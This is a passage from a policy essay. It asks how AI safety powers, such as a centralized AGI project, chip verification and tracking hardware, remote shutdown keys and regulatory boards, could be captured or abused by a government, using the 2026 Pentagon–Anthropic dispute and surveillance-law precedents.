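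The single project is the most dangerous design because it creates exclusive access by law. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but describes how it might get one. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct essential supplies in the name of national defence. If he directed enough computing power to a government project, private developers would have too little left for frontier training, even without a law banning it. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

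She proposes seven safety features for such a project:

- required reports on dangerous capabilities, with protected channels for dissent
- agreed thresholds for pausing, which technical staff as well as leaders could trigger
- a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress
- internal auditors and a separate team to estimate risk
- a division to plan for crises abroad and for "internal power grabs"
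- work on verifying international agreements
- limits on how far AI may automate the project's own research

Several of these safeguards would slow an autocrat down. An engineer could object anonymously through a representative, and the board could refuse to let the project train a new model. But reports on dangerous capabilities would go to the board, officials in the executive branch, and the project's own audit and risk teams. If the president were seizing power, many of the people receiving those reports would work for him. The board's independence would depend on who appoints its members and whether the president could dismiss them.

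The best argument for a single project is that it would not have to race domestic rivals, so it could stop when its models looked dangerous. It might also protect the models better from foreign spies. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. That seems right, but the hardest judgment is whether they need it. If a single project doubled the illustrative probability of capture to 0.2 and raised the probability of permanence from 0.2 to 0.5, the whole chain would become five times as likely.

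### When the overseer is also a customer

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for two purposes. The dispute arose from military contracts rather than an effort to prevent AI takeover, but it is the best recent evidence of how a government behaves when it both buys AI and decides which AI is a risk.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law is a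 weak safeguard against mass surveillance if lawmakers assumed that watching everyone would take too many staff.

On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

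The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company after the ban, and that the government was still discussing using its Mythos model. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that honest enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

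The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a serious argument for the government's side. It says that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, but the company's limits existed only in a contract. According to Lin's order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

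The episode also suggests that one company's refusal does little to restrain a government. A coup fails if enough of the people it needs refuse, whereas a government buying AI needs only one willing supplier. If each of four suppliers had an 80% chance of refusing and decided independently, all four would refuse only about 41% of the time. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since made deals with other firms that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one developer to build a secret loyalty into every system, but it also makes each supplier's objections easier to ignore.

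As a customer, the Pentagon wants as few restrictions as possible, while an overseer sometimes has to insist on them. The two roles already overlap, because the NSA, whose director decides which models the June order covers, is part of the Pentagon. The Commerce Department's letter restricting Anthropic's models also arrived while the company was suing the government. The letter and the lawsuit may have been unrelated, but a company in that position can't safely assume so, and may concede contract terms to protect a model release.

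A new bill would add to the overlap. It would have the defence secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors, Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill is reasonable because the Defense Department needs to know what it is buying, but the public also needs to know how the department uses it. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) relied on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

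None of this amounts to lock-in. Anthropic is still in business, and Lin's ruling stood after the appeals court's decision. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials supported the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

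### Warning signs and a test of reversibility

Some signs of capture are visible well before anyone cancels an election:

- Officials use a safety power to win an argument about something else, such as a contract or a company's public statements.
- The agency that judges models also buys them, or reports to someone who does.
- AI replaces people whose refusal would matter, such as soldiers, prosecutors or election staff, and the new systems take orders from one office.
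- A leader has access to a version of a model that the auditors cannot test.
- Audit reports stop appearing, or the auditors lose their jobs after an unwelcome one.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation, but several together, under a leader who is also attacking the courts or the press, would be a good reason to suspend the power until someone independent had investigated.

Before any measure passes, a drafter can also ask whether the next government could switch it off within a year, and who could block the attempt.

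The legal part is often easy. A new president can revoke the June order in a day, and a new regulator can start approving what the old one refused. The practical part is harder, as the Pentagon found. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, a deadline that fell in early September. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The press reports they cite about the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, and the lawsuits may have made the job less urgent. Still, the government badly wanted to stop using Claude, and had adopted it only about two years before.

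Judging whether a power could be removed requires naming who could obstruct its shutdown. A court might delay it, which is often healthy. A supplier might refuse to hand over data, a treaty partner might object, or a security agency might keep copies of records it was supposed to delete. Courts can also be slow to restrain a power. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A measure fails the test if the only person who could stop the shutdown is the one who benefits from the power, or if the power could help its holder prevent any next government from taking office.

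A regulator that can only refuse permission should usually pass a test of whether its powers could be undone within a year, although a company it has bankrupted will not come back. Inspectors can leave a company within weeks, but the information they copied may stay in government files. A single state project would probably fail the test unless other developers had survived, because rebuilding an industry takes longer than a year. Its leaders could also say, perhaps truthfully, that the models were too dangerous to hand over or leave unguarded, but an autocrat would make the same claim.

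A measure can become harder to remove as the government comes to depend on it. Suppose an agency runs 30 essential systems on one model and can replace three a month. It could switch the model off in ten months, or in fifteen if other offices keep adding one new system a month.

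## Choosing checks that reveal no more than they must

A measure is easier to undo if its inspectors never needed to copy sensitive information. Engineers have proposed several ways for inspectors to confirm that a developer is following a rule without seeing its models or its users' conversations. Some are already in use, while others are still only proposals.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

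1. The developer's account of its computing is accurate.
2. The computing it describes follows the rule.
3. Its known data centres are not doing other large-scale work in secret.
4. Nobody is running a large data centre that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors have to look beyond the companies they already know only to check the fourth claim, and even then they are looking for buildings and chips. The paper covers only computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, partly because checks on smaller machines could extend to consumer hardware.

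### What a random sample can prove

Suppose a developer has ten million records of its training work, and 1% of them break the rule. If an inspector opens 300 at random, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Any particular record has only a 0.003% chance of being opened. At the same violation rate, 300 checks would work almost as well on ten billion records.

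A small sample is very unlikely to find something rare. If just one of the ten million records breaks the rule, 300 checks have a 0.003% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require checking 9.5 million. Government lawyers reasoned this way in 2006 to justify the bulk collection of phone records. Sampling works for a rule that a violator has to break many times, such as a limit on the size of a training run, but not for finding one escaped agent or one dangerous conversation. Leaving such searches out of a monitoring law removes the main argument for collecting everything.

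False alarms accumulate over many checks in the same way. If each check wrongly flags an innocent record 1% of the time, an honest company that faces 300 checks has a 95% chance of at least one flag. If a single flag entitled officials to look at everything, almost every company would face full inspection. With one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the chance of any flag would fall to 0.3%.

The developer must also be unable to rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspector wants. To ensure this, the developer keeps the files but gives the inspector a hash of each one, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. When the inspector later asks for a file, its hash must match the one already handed over, and changing even one letter of the file would produce a different hash.

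Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would hash the data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors would receive only the hashes and pick some at random. The developer would then send the matching data to a sealed facility, which would report whether the data complies. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 checks would have about a 96% chance of detecting it. They have simulated the device in software but have not yet tested it in hardware.

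The design has a serious drawback for the public because the developer has to keep all the hashed data for as long as it may need to prove compliance. When the data centre runs a chatbot, that data includes what users typed. Even if the inspectors never read those conversations, another agency could demand them or a later government could seize them. A law that uses this method should apply it to training and leave users' conversations out, or at least set a short deadline for deleting them.

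### Two precedents from arms control

Weapons inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The host can't refuse, but it can use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers, or let inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that a company doesn't reveal a new drug. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

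That last duty is worth copying in an AI law because it lets a company protect its secrets without ending the inquiry. The precedent is weaker as evidence that the procedure works under pressure, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

Nuclear warheads pose a harder problem, because the radiation that proves an object is a warhead also reveals its design. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on an "information barrier" to let inspectors verify warheads without learning their design. Inside a closed system, a detector measures the radiation, and a computer checks the result against agreed conditions, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

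The host worries that such a machine will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that it will always indicate a pass. The two sides can address both worries by designing it together and building several identical copies. The inspector then chooses one to use and another to take apart. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain could not lawfully teach it how to make them.

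In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never record the secret. The host preloads them with the negative of the image that a real warhead would produce. If the object is genuine, its image cancels out the negative and the inspector sees a blank picture. The method worked in a laboratory test on metal cubes two years later. But no arms control treaty has yet depended on either method to authenticate warheads, so both are better evidence of what engineers can design than of what rival states will accept.

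### Counting chips and metering electricity

A chip count is the least revealing check and the most familiar. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how it works under American export law. Inspectors visit a data centre, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, and compare them with the export records. They learn how many chips are there and who has them, but not what the chips are computing.

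Visits take time and money, so Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking the owner to send particular chips, chosen at random, to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would help to show that the chips were still in the country. This shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls, and it would need a central register of chips.

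Electricity meters, which data centres already have, show how heavily a site is using its computers. Training BLOOM, an early language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power use alone isn't enough to tell AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published error rates for attempts to do so.

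Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, in settings where nobody was trying to hide anything. But if only 20 of 1,000 large jobs are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it correctly flags 19 and wrongly flags 49, so only 28% of its flags are right. Such a flag could justify asking the operator about the job, but not ordering the operator to halt it.

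### Measuring how far away a chip is

A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In practice the limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres, since signals move more slowly through cables. Each chip signs its reply with its own secret key, so the server can tell which chip answered. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how several servers in known places can narrow down the chip's location, and describes a version that still works if someone has compromised a few of the servers.

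A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because a busy network can also delay the reply of a chip that is where it should be. A missing or late reply should therefore prompt a question or a visit, never an automatic penalty.

The method is ready or nearly ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would be ready in two to four years and called it relatively imprecise. By September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald thought it could be working in about a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing optional location software that will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The imprecision is good for privacy,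 since the regulator usually needs to know only whether a chip is in an approved country.

The Chip Security Act would put such checks into American law. Its purpose is to stop smuggling to China, so it is not a preventive measure as defined here, but a preventive measure could use the equipment it would create. A House committee approved it by voice vote in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Within a year of its passage, exported AI chips would need some way to check for illegal diversion. The Commerce Department would choose the method, which could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a signal-delay check.

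Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the sampling calculation supports this criticism, because it works only if the owner can't predict the sample.

The bill now has a good chance of passing. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it in July as one of three chip bills likely to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last needed to attach three export-control bills.

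### Signed statements from secure hardware

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip or computer about what it is or what it has run, which an outsider can check. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When the chip starts up, it loads only software with an approved signature. It can then use the key to sign a summary of the program it ran, the data it used and the result.

Many of these chips also have a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't look into. A regulator and a developer can both read a test program in advance. The regulator then loads the test questions and the developer loads the model, both in encrypted form, and they receive only a pass or a fail, without seeing what the other loaded. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy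 software.

Nvidia's H100 already has these features. But in April 2026 Ansari wrote that they did not yet cover work spread across many chips, and training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of them. For now, attestation is better suited to testing a finished model than to following a whole training run.

Everyone also has to trust the company that made the chip. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure hardware. Software updates can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the circuits usually stays for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore also consider separate monitoring devices, which engineers could design purely for security and add to existing machines.

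### Re-running parts of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check how a developer trained a model. The method builds on earlier work called proof-of-learning and has three parts. Software on the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer keeps enough information about the run to show how training produced each snapshot. Inspectors monitor the chip supply so that nobody can amass a large untracked stock.

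Snapshots work as a check because training proceeds in small steps. If inspectors start from one snapshot and repeat the recorded steps on the recorded data, they should arrive at the next snapshot. Suppose a run has 10,000 stretches between snapshots and inspectors repeat 300 of them. If the developer's account is false for 1% of the stretches, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones. The repeats take 3% of the original computing, or about $3 million for a $100 million run.

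Somebody has to handle the weights during this check, and they are a developer's most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small group of computers that the inspector and the developer both guard. The inspector supplies the machines and makes sure they work as they should, while the developer controls what leaves the room. This lets the inspector learn whether the sampled stretches match the developer's account without the weights leaving the room.

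Ansari still rates these protocols as needing research. One difficulty is that the same calculation can give slightly different answers on different machines, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept as innocent. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent progress in getting models to give identical outputs under fixed conditions, which would remove much of that judgment.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

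A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. Someone who was guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend is then convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

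A developer could in principle use the same idea to prove that it trained a model on certain data with fewer than 10^25 operations, without revealing the model, the data or the exact number of operations. Unlike an attestation, the proof would not require trusting a chip maker. It would also give mathematical certainty about the whole run, whereas repeating a sample of the run gives only a probability.

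The obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs take. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that proving how a developer trained a model is much harder than proving that a model gave a certain answer, because training is long, often random, and far more complex. Researchers have measured which parts of a training proof take the most computing, and a system called Kaizen combines proofs of many training steps. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presented an implementation for large language models. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still treats the computing required as the main problem for proofs about AI, and proposes special hardware to reduce the burden. If we assume that a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the training, proving a $100 million run would cost $100 billion.

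Much smaller proofs could be useful sooner. A company could prove that a year of signed meter readings adds up to less than a legal limit without disclosing any of the readings. The proof would be only as reliable as the meters, but it would cover a few thousand numbers instead of every step of training.

### A supervisor sealed in with the chip

The most ambitious proposal puts a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this a flexHEG. The second processor can monitor everything that goes into or out of the AI chip. It could combine its records with those of thousands of others into one signed claim, for instance that a training run stayed below a limit. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys.

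FlexHEGs could also enforce rules by halting a forbidden training run. Whoever controlled the rules could change them by updating the software, without renegotiating a treaty.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible, but think strong physical security could take several years. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the devices as conceptual. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A law passed in 2027 that relied on flexHEGs might therefore not work as intended until the 2030s, and officials would probably use more intrusive methods in the meantime.

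### Which checks would help a repressive government

Most of this research aims to protect companies and states from one another. Baker and colleagues also consider the privacy of people whose details appear in AI data, but a treaty partner who might steal a model poses a different threat from a government that wants to monitor its own citizens.

| Check | What an inspector learns | What stays private | What a repressive government could gain |
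|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Who has how many chips, and where | All computing | A list of sites to seize |
| Power readings | When a site works hard | The content of the work | Grounds to search a site |
| Signal delay | A chip's rough location | All computing | A map of who could run AI independently |
| Attestation | Which software ran, and test results | Model and data | A say over which software counts as approved |
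| Re-running a sample | Whether records match | Weights, if the room is secure | Stored training records |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether one statement is true | Everything else | Answers to any question it can compel |
| FlexHEG | Agreed claims | Everything else | Control of the chips, if the device enforces rules |

A check that keeps the underlying data private can still reveal something a government could abuse. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and model and auditors can later request the result of any function they choose. One function might count the operations used in training, and another might test whether a chatbot ever criticises the president. The government could learn the answer without seeing any conversations, and then order the company to change the model. A law therefore has to list the permitted questions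 as well as the permitted methods.

Baker and colleagues also consider three checks that need no new hardware: whistleblowing by staff, interviews, and spying by national intelligence agencies. Whistleblowing seems the least open to abuse, because employees report only what they believe to be a violation, and they can report misconduct by officials too. It works best when many people would have to keep a secret, and large models have involved many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. But as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything. Interviews are riskier, and Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the developer's consent, which makes them useful against a hostile state but also makes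 it dangerous for a government to use them domestically.

### Who holds the off switch

Whoever can disable a chip remotely has power over the people who use it. In one design, the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed unless it periodically receives a new digital licence. A government that controlled the licences could shut down a newspaper's servers or an opposition party's AI service without sending anyone to the building. Ansari thinks many states will refuse to give one authority so much leverage over them, and citizens have as much reason to worry as foreign governments.

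The usual answer is to split the signing key, using software that makes an order valid only if enough of several people or institutions sign it. Suppose five independent institutions each have a 10% chance of falling under a would-be autocrat's control. If any three must sign a halting order, the chance that he controls enough of them is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. But splitting the key achieves almost nothing if he appoints all five.

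A split key also protects people from a shutdown only if the chip keeps running until enough keyholders order it to stop. Petrie and colleagues suggest licences that all or a majority of a group of governments would have to approve. If all five institutions in the example had to sign before a chip could keep running, any one of them could stop it by refusing, and the chance that the autocrat controlled at least one would be 41%. The same problem affects the proposal that flexHEGs should block the chip unless they install an update every few months, since whoever signs the updates could disable every chip by not signing.

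Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs, and nobody has settled who should choose the keyholders or what happens if one doesn't respond. Until someone has built and tested such a system, a drafter would do better to leave remote shutdown out of the hardware. Without it, officials can still order a known data centre to stop, and the people who work there can see the order and contest it.

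Open designs make it harder to hide an off switch or a spying function, because outside experts can study the plans. The experts still have to confirm that the devices match the plans. If 1% of the devices were altered, experts who took apart 300 at random would find at least one altered device about 95% of the time, but they would probably miss an alteration made to only a few devices in important places.

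Mutual inspection lets each side watch the other. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, an optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the device sends to the inspector, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. In nuclear arms control, the host country's representatives likewise accompany foreign inspectors throughout their visits.

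Rival states have good reason to insist on such arrangements, but a company facing its own government has much less bargaining power. A domestic law could make inspection more mutual by applying the same checks to the government's own AI data centres and giving the results to people the government did not appoint. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

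### Critics of monitoring hardware

Nvidia's slogan against such measures is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and the worry is that a feature built for regulators could also let in criminals or foreign spies. *The Chip Security Act*, a web page from campaigners for the bill, replies that the law "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or similar feature. That stops the Commerce Department from demanding one under this law, but a manufacturer could still add one, and another law could still require it.

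The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The existing prototype is evidence that tracking is feasible, but it doesn't settle whether the feature would be secure. A location check adds less risk than an off switch, since an intruder could learn roughly where a chip is but couldn't disable it.

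Petrie and colleagues accept much of the criticism of their proposal, writing that a worldwide regime to control computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. This would protect one state from another, but governments that all dislike dissent might agree on rules against it. The possible basic rules they list also include "irrevocably allowed workloads", which would protect some uses of computing from any later ban.

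They add that devices which only verify would give states no new coercive power, because a determined state can already build comprehensive surveillance. That is true of a state like China, but it is less reassuring elsewhere, because such surveillance is expensive and conspicuous to build from nothing. A government that inherited monitoring devices in every data centre would find much of it already built.

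The Chip Security Act shows how a narrow check could widen. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, reports that the Senate version would have the Commerce Secretary study further security features within a year, including "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing). If the Secretary found them appropriate, chip makers might have to add them within two years of the study. A rule about where chips are could then expand to cover what people do with them, without another vote in Congress unless the final text required one.

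## Writing legal limits that hold under pressure

Lawmakers have tried many ways to keep a power from expanding, as the Chip Security Act's might, and most of those safeguards have been used long enough to judge.

### Expiry dates and forgotten votes

A sunset clause works best when renewal takes effort. Section 215 lapsed because renewal required the agreement of both houses and the president, whereas a president can renew a national emergency with a signature. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* notes that the National Emergencies Act also required Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. Congress ignored this duty for more than 40 years, and the emergencies continued.

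Congressional inaction would end emergencies instead of prolonging them if each one expired unless Congress voted to keep it. The Brennan Center supports bills that would end an emergency after 30 days without such a vote. Any member could force the vote, and senators could not filibuster it. The conservative Heritage Foundation recommends a limit of no more than two years. It also wants to repeal emergency powers wherever Congress could act quickly enough itself, citing the declaration of war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor.

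The expiry date also has to apply to orders issued before the law expires. Section 702 has expired, but collection under it continues because of a court approval from March. The privacy group EPIC calls that approval the only legal document allowing the programme to continue.

### Judges who hear one side

Requiring a judge's approval is an old idea in American emergency law. Under a 1792 act, the president could call out the militia against an insurrection only after a judge certified that local law enforcement could not cope. In 1794, George Washington obtained a certificate from Justice James Wilson before using this power against the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt. Congress dropped the requirement the following year.

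The secret surveillance court refused only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, though judges also send applications back, and during three months of 2013 about a quarter changed substantially before approval. The court's bigger weakness is that its judges see only what the government chooses to include. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, and the department conceded that at least two of the four were invalid.

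Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to hear from an outside lawyer who argues against the government. That year, one argued unsuccessfully that the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data were unlawful. In 2018 others helped persuade a different judge that the FBI was not keeping proper records of those searches, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. An opposing lawyer can make a difference, but the judge may decide not to appoint one. A company facing a halting order has its own lawyers, so it matters more whether they can see the evidence.

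### Publication, whistleblowers and bans on reuse

Public statistics have been among the easier successes. The government's yearly count of FBI searches let outsiders see the number fall from almost three million to a few thousand. But a count doesn't show why a court approved something, and officials have been slower to publish those reasons. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported on 24 September that the legal deadline for declassifying the surveillance court's latest opinion had passed almost two weeks earlier. The opinion was 72 days overdue when EPIC sued to obtain it, according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. The government had faced few consequences for missing the deadline other than that lawsuit.

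Whistleblower protections have a poor record in intelligence work. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, took his concerns about surveillance to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. They dropped all ten a year later when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but by then his career was over. Edward Snowden later cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going to the press.

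AI companies have also discouraged staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. California's 2025 law on frontier AI bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Such laws mainly cover misconduct by companies, but a government tester who knows that a halting order rests on false evidence needs protection too.

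Bans on reusing data last only as long as legislators want them to. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the Census Bureau later gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Germany's lorry toll law has held up better. It forbids anyone to use or seize the toll records under any other statute, and the ban has survived police requests for access. A short deadline for deleting data is safer than either ban, because a later legislature cannot release records that no longer exist.

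### The board that lost its members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote the fullest public account of the phone records programme, which shows how useful a watchdog with access to secrets can be. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, one of whom had two days left in her term. Another seat was already vacant, so only one member remained, according to a news report republished by FIPA, a Canadian privacy association. That is too few for the Board's quorum of three.

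Two of the members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had rebuked the NSA over its alert list in 2009, ruled for them in May 2025. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his reasoning that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee.

The federal appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's ruling on 1 July. Congress must use very clear language to restrict dismissals, and the Board's statute contains no such language. The order, the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), relies mainly on that omission. LeBlanc and Felten argued that the Board could not do its work without protection from dismissal. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had let similar dismissals stand despite the same argument.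 Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025) record in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that the appeals court then put the case on hold to await a larger one. The case was still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the members.

The loss also mattered abroad. LeBlanc told Just Security that an agreement letting companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States relied substantially on the Board's reporting. Partners in an AI treaty might similarly rely on each other's watchdogs, with no say over whether the watchdogs' members keep their jobs.

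### Can an AI regulator inside a ministry be independent?

The larger case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Its statute let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), six Supreme Court justices held the restriction unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

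The majority was concerned about accountability. If no elected official can dismiss a regulator, voters have little control over what it does, and an AI agency with halting powers could become dangerous itself. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling leaves a president with "far greater power than ever before", as Talking Points Memo reports. Her worry is closer to the risk of capture, because the president is best placed to turn a safety agency against opponents.

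On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. An AI agency probably couldn't claim the same exception, because *Slaughter* links the Federal Reserve to the national banks of the early republic, and no AI regulator has such a history.

The president can therefore almost certainly dismiss any American official who has the power to halt AI models, and moving the agency out of the Commerce Department would change little. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the Court left open whether a president can directly remove officials whom agency leaders appoint. Even if a president can't, the under secretary would have little protection, because the president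 can dismiss a Secretary who refuses to remove the under secretary.

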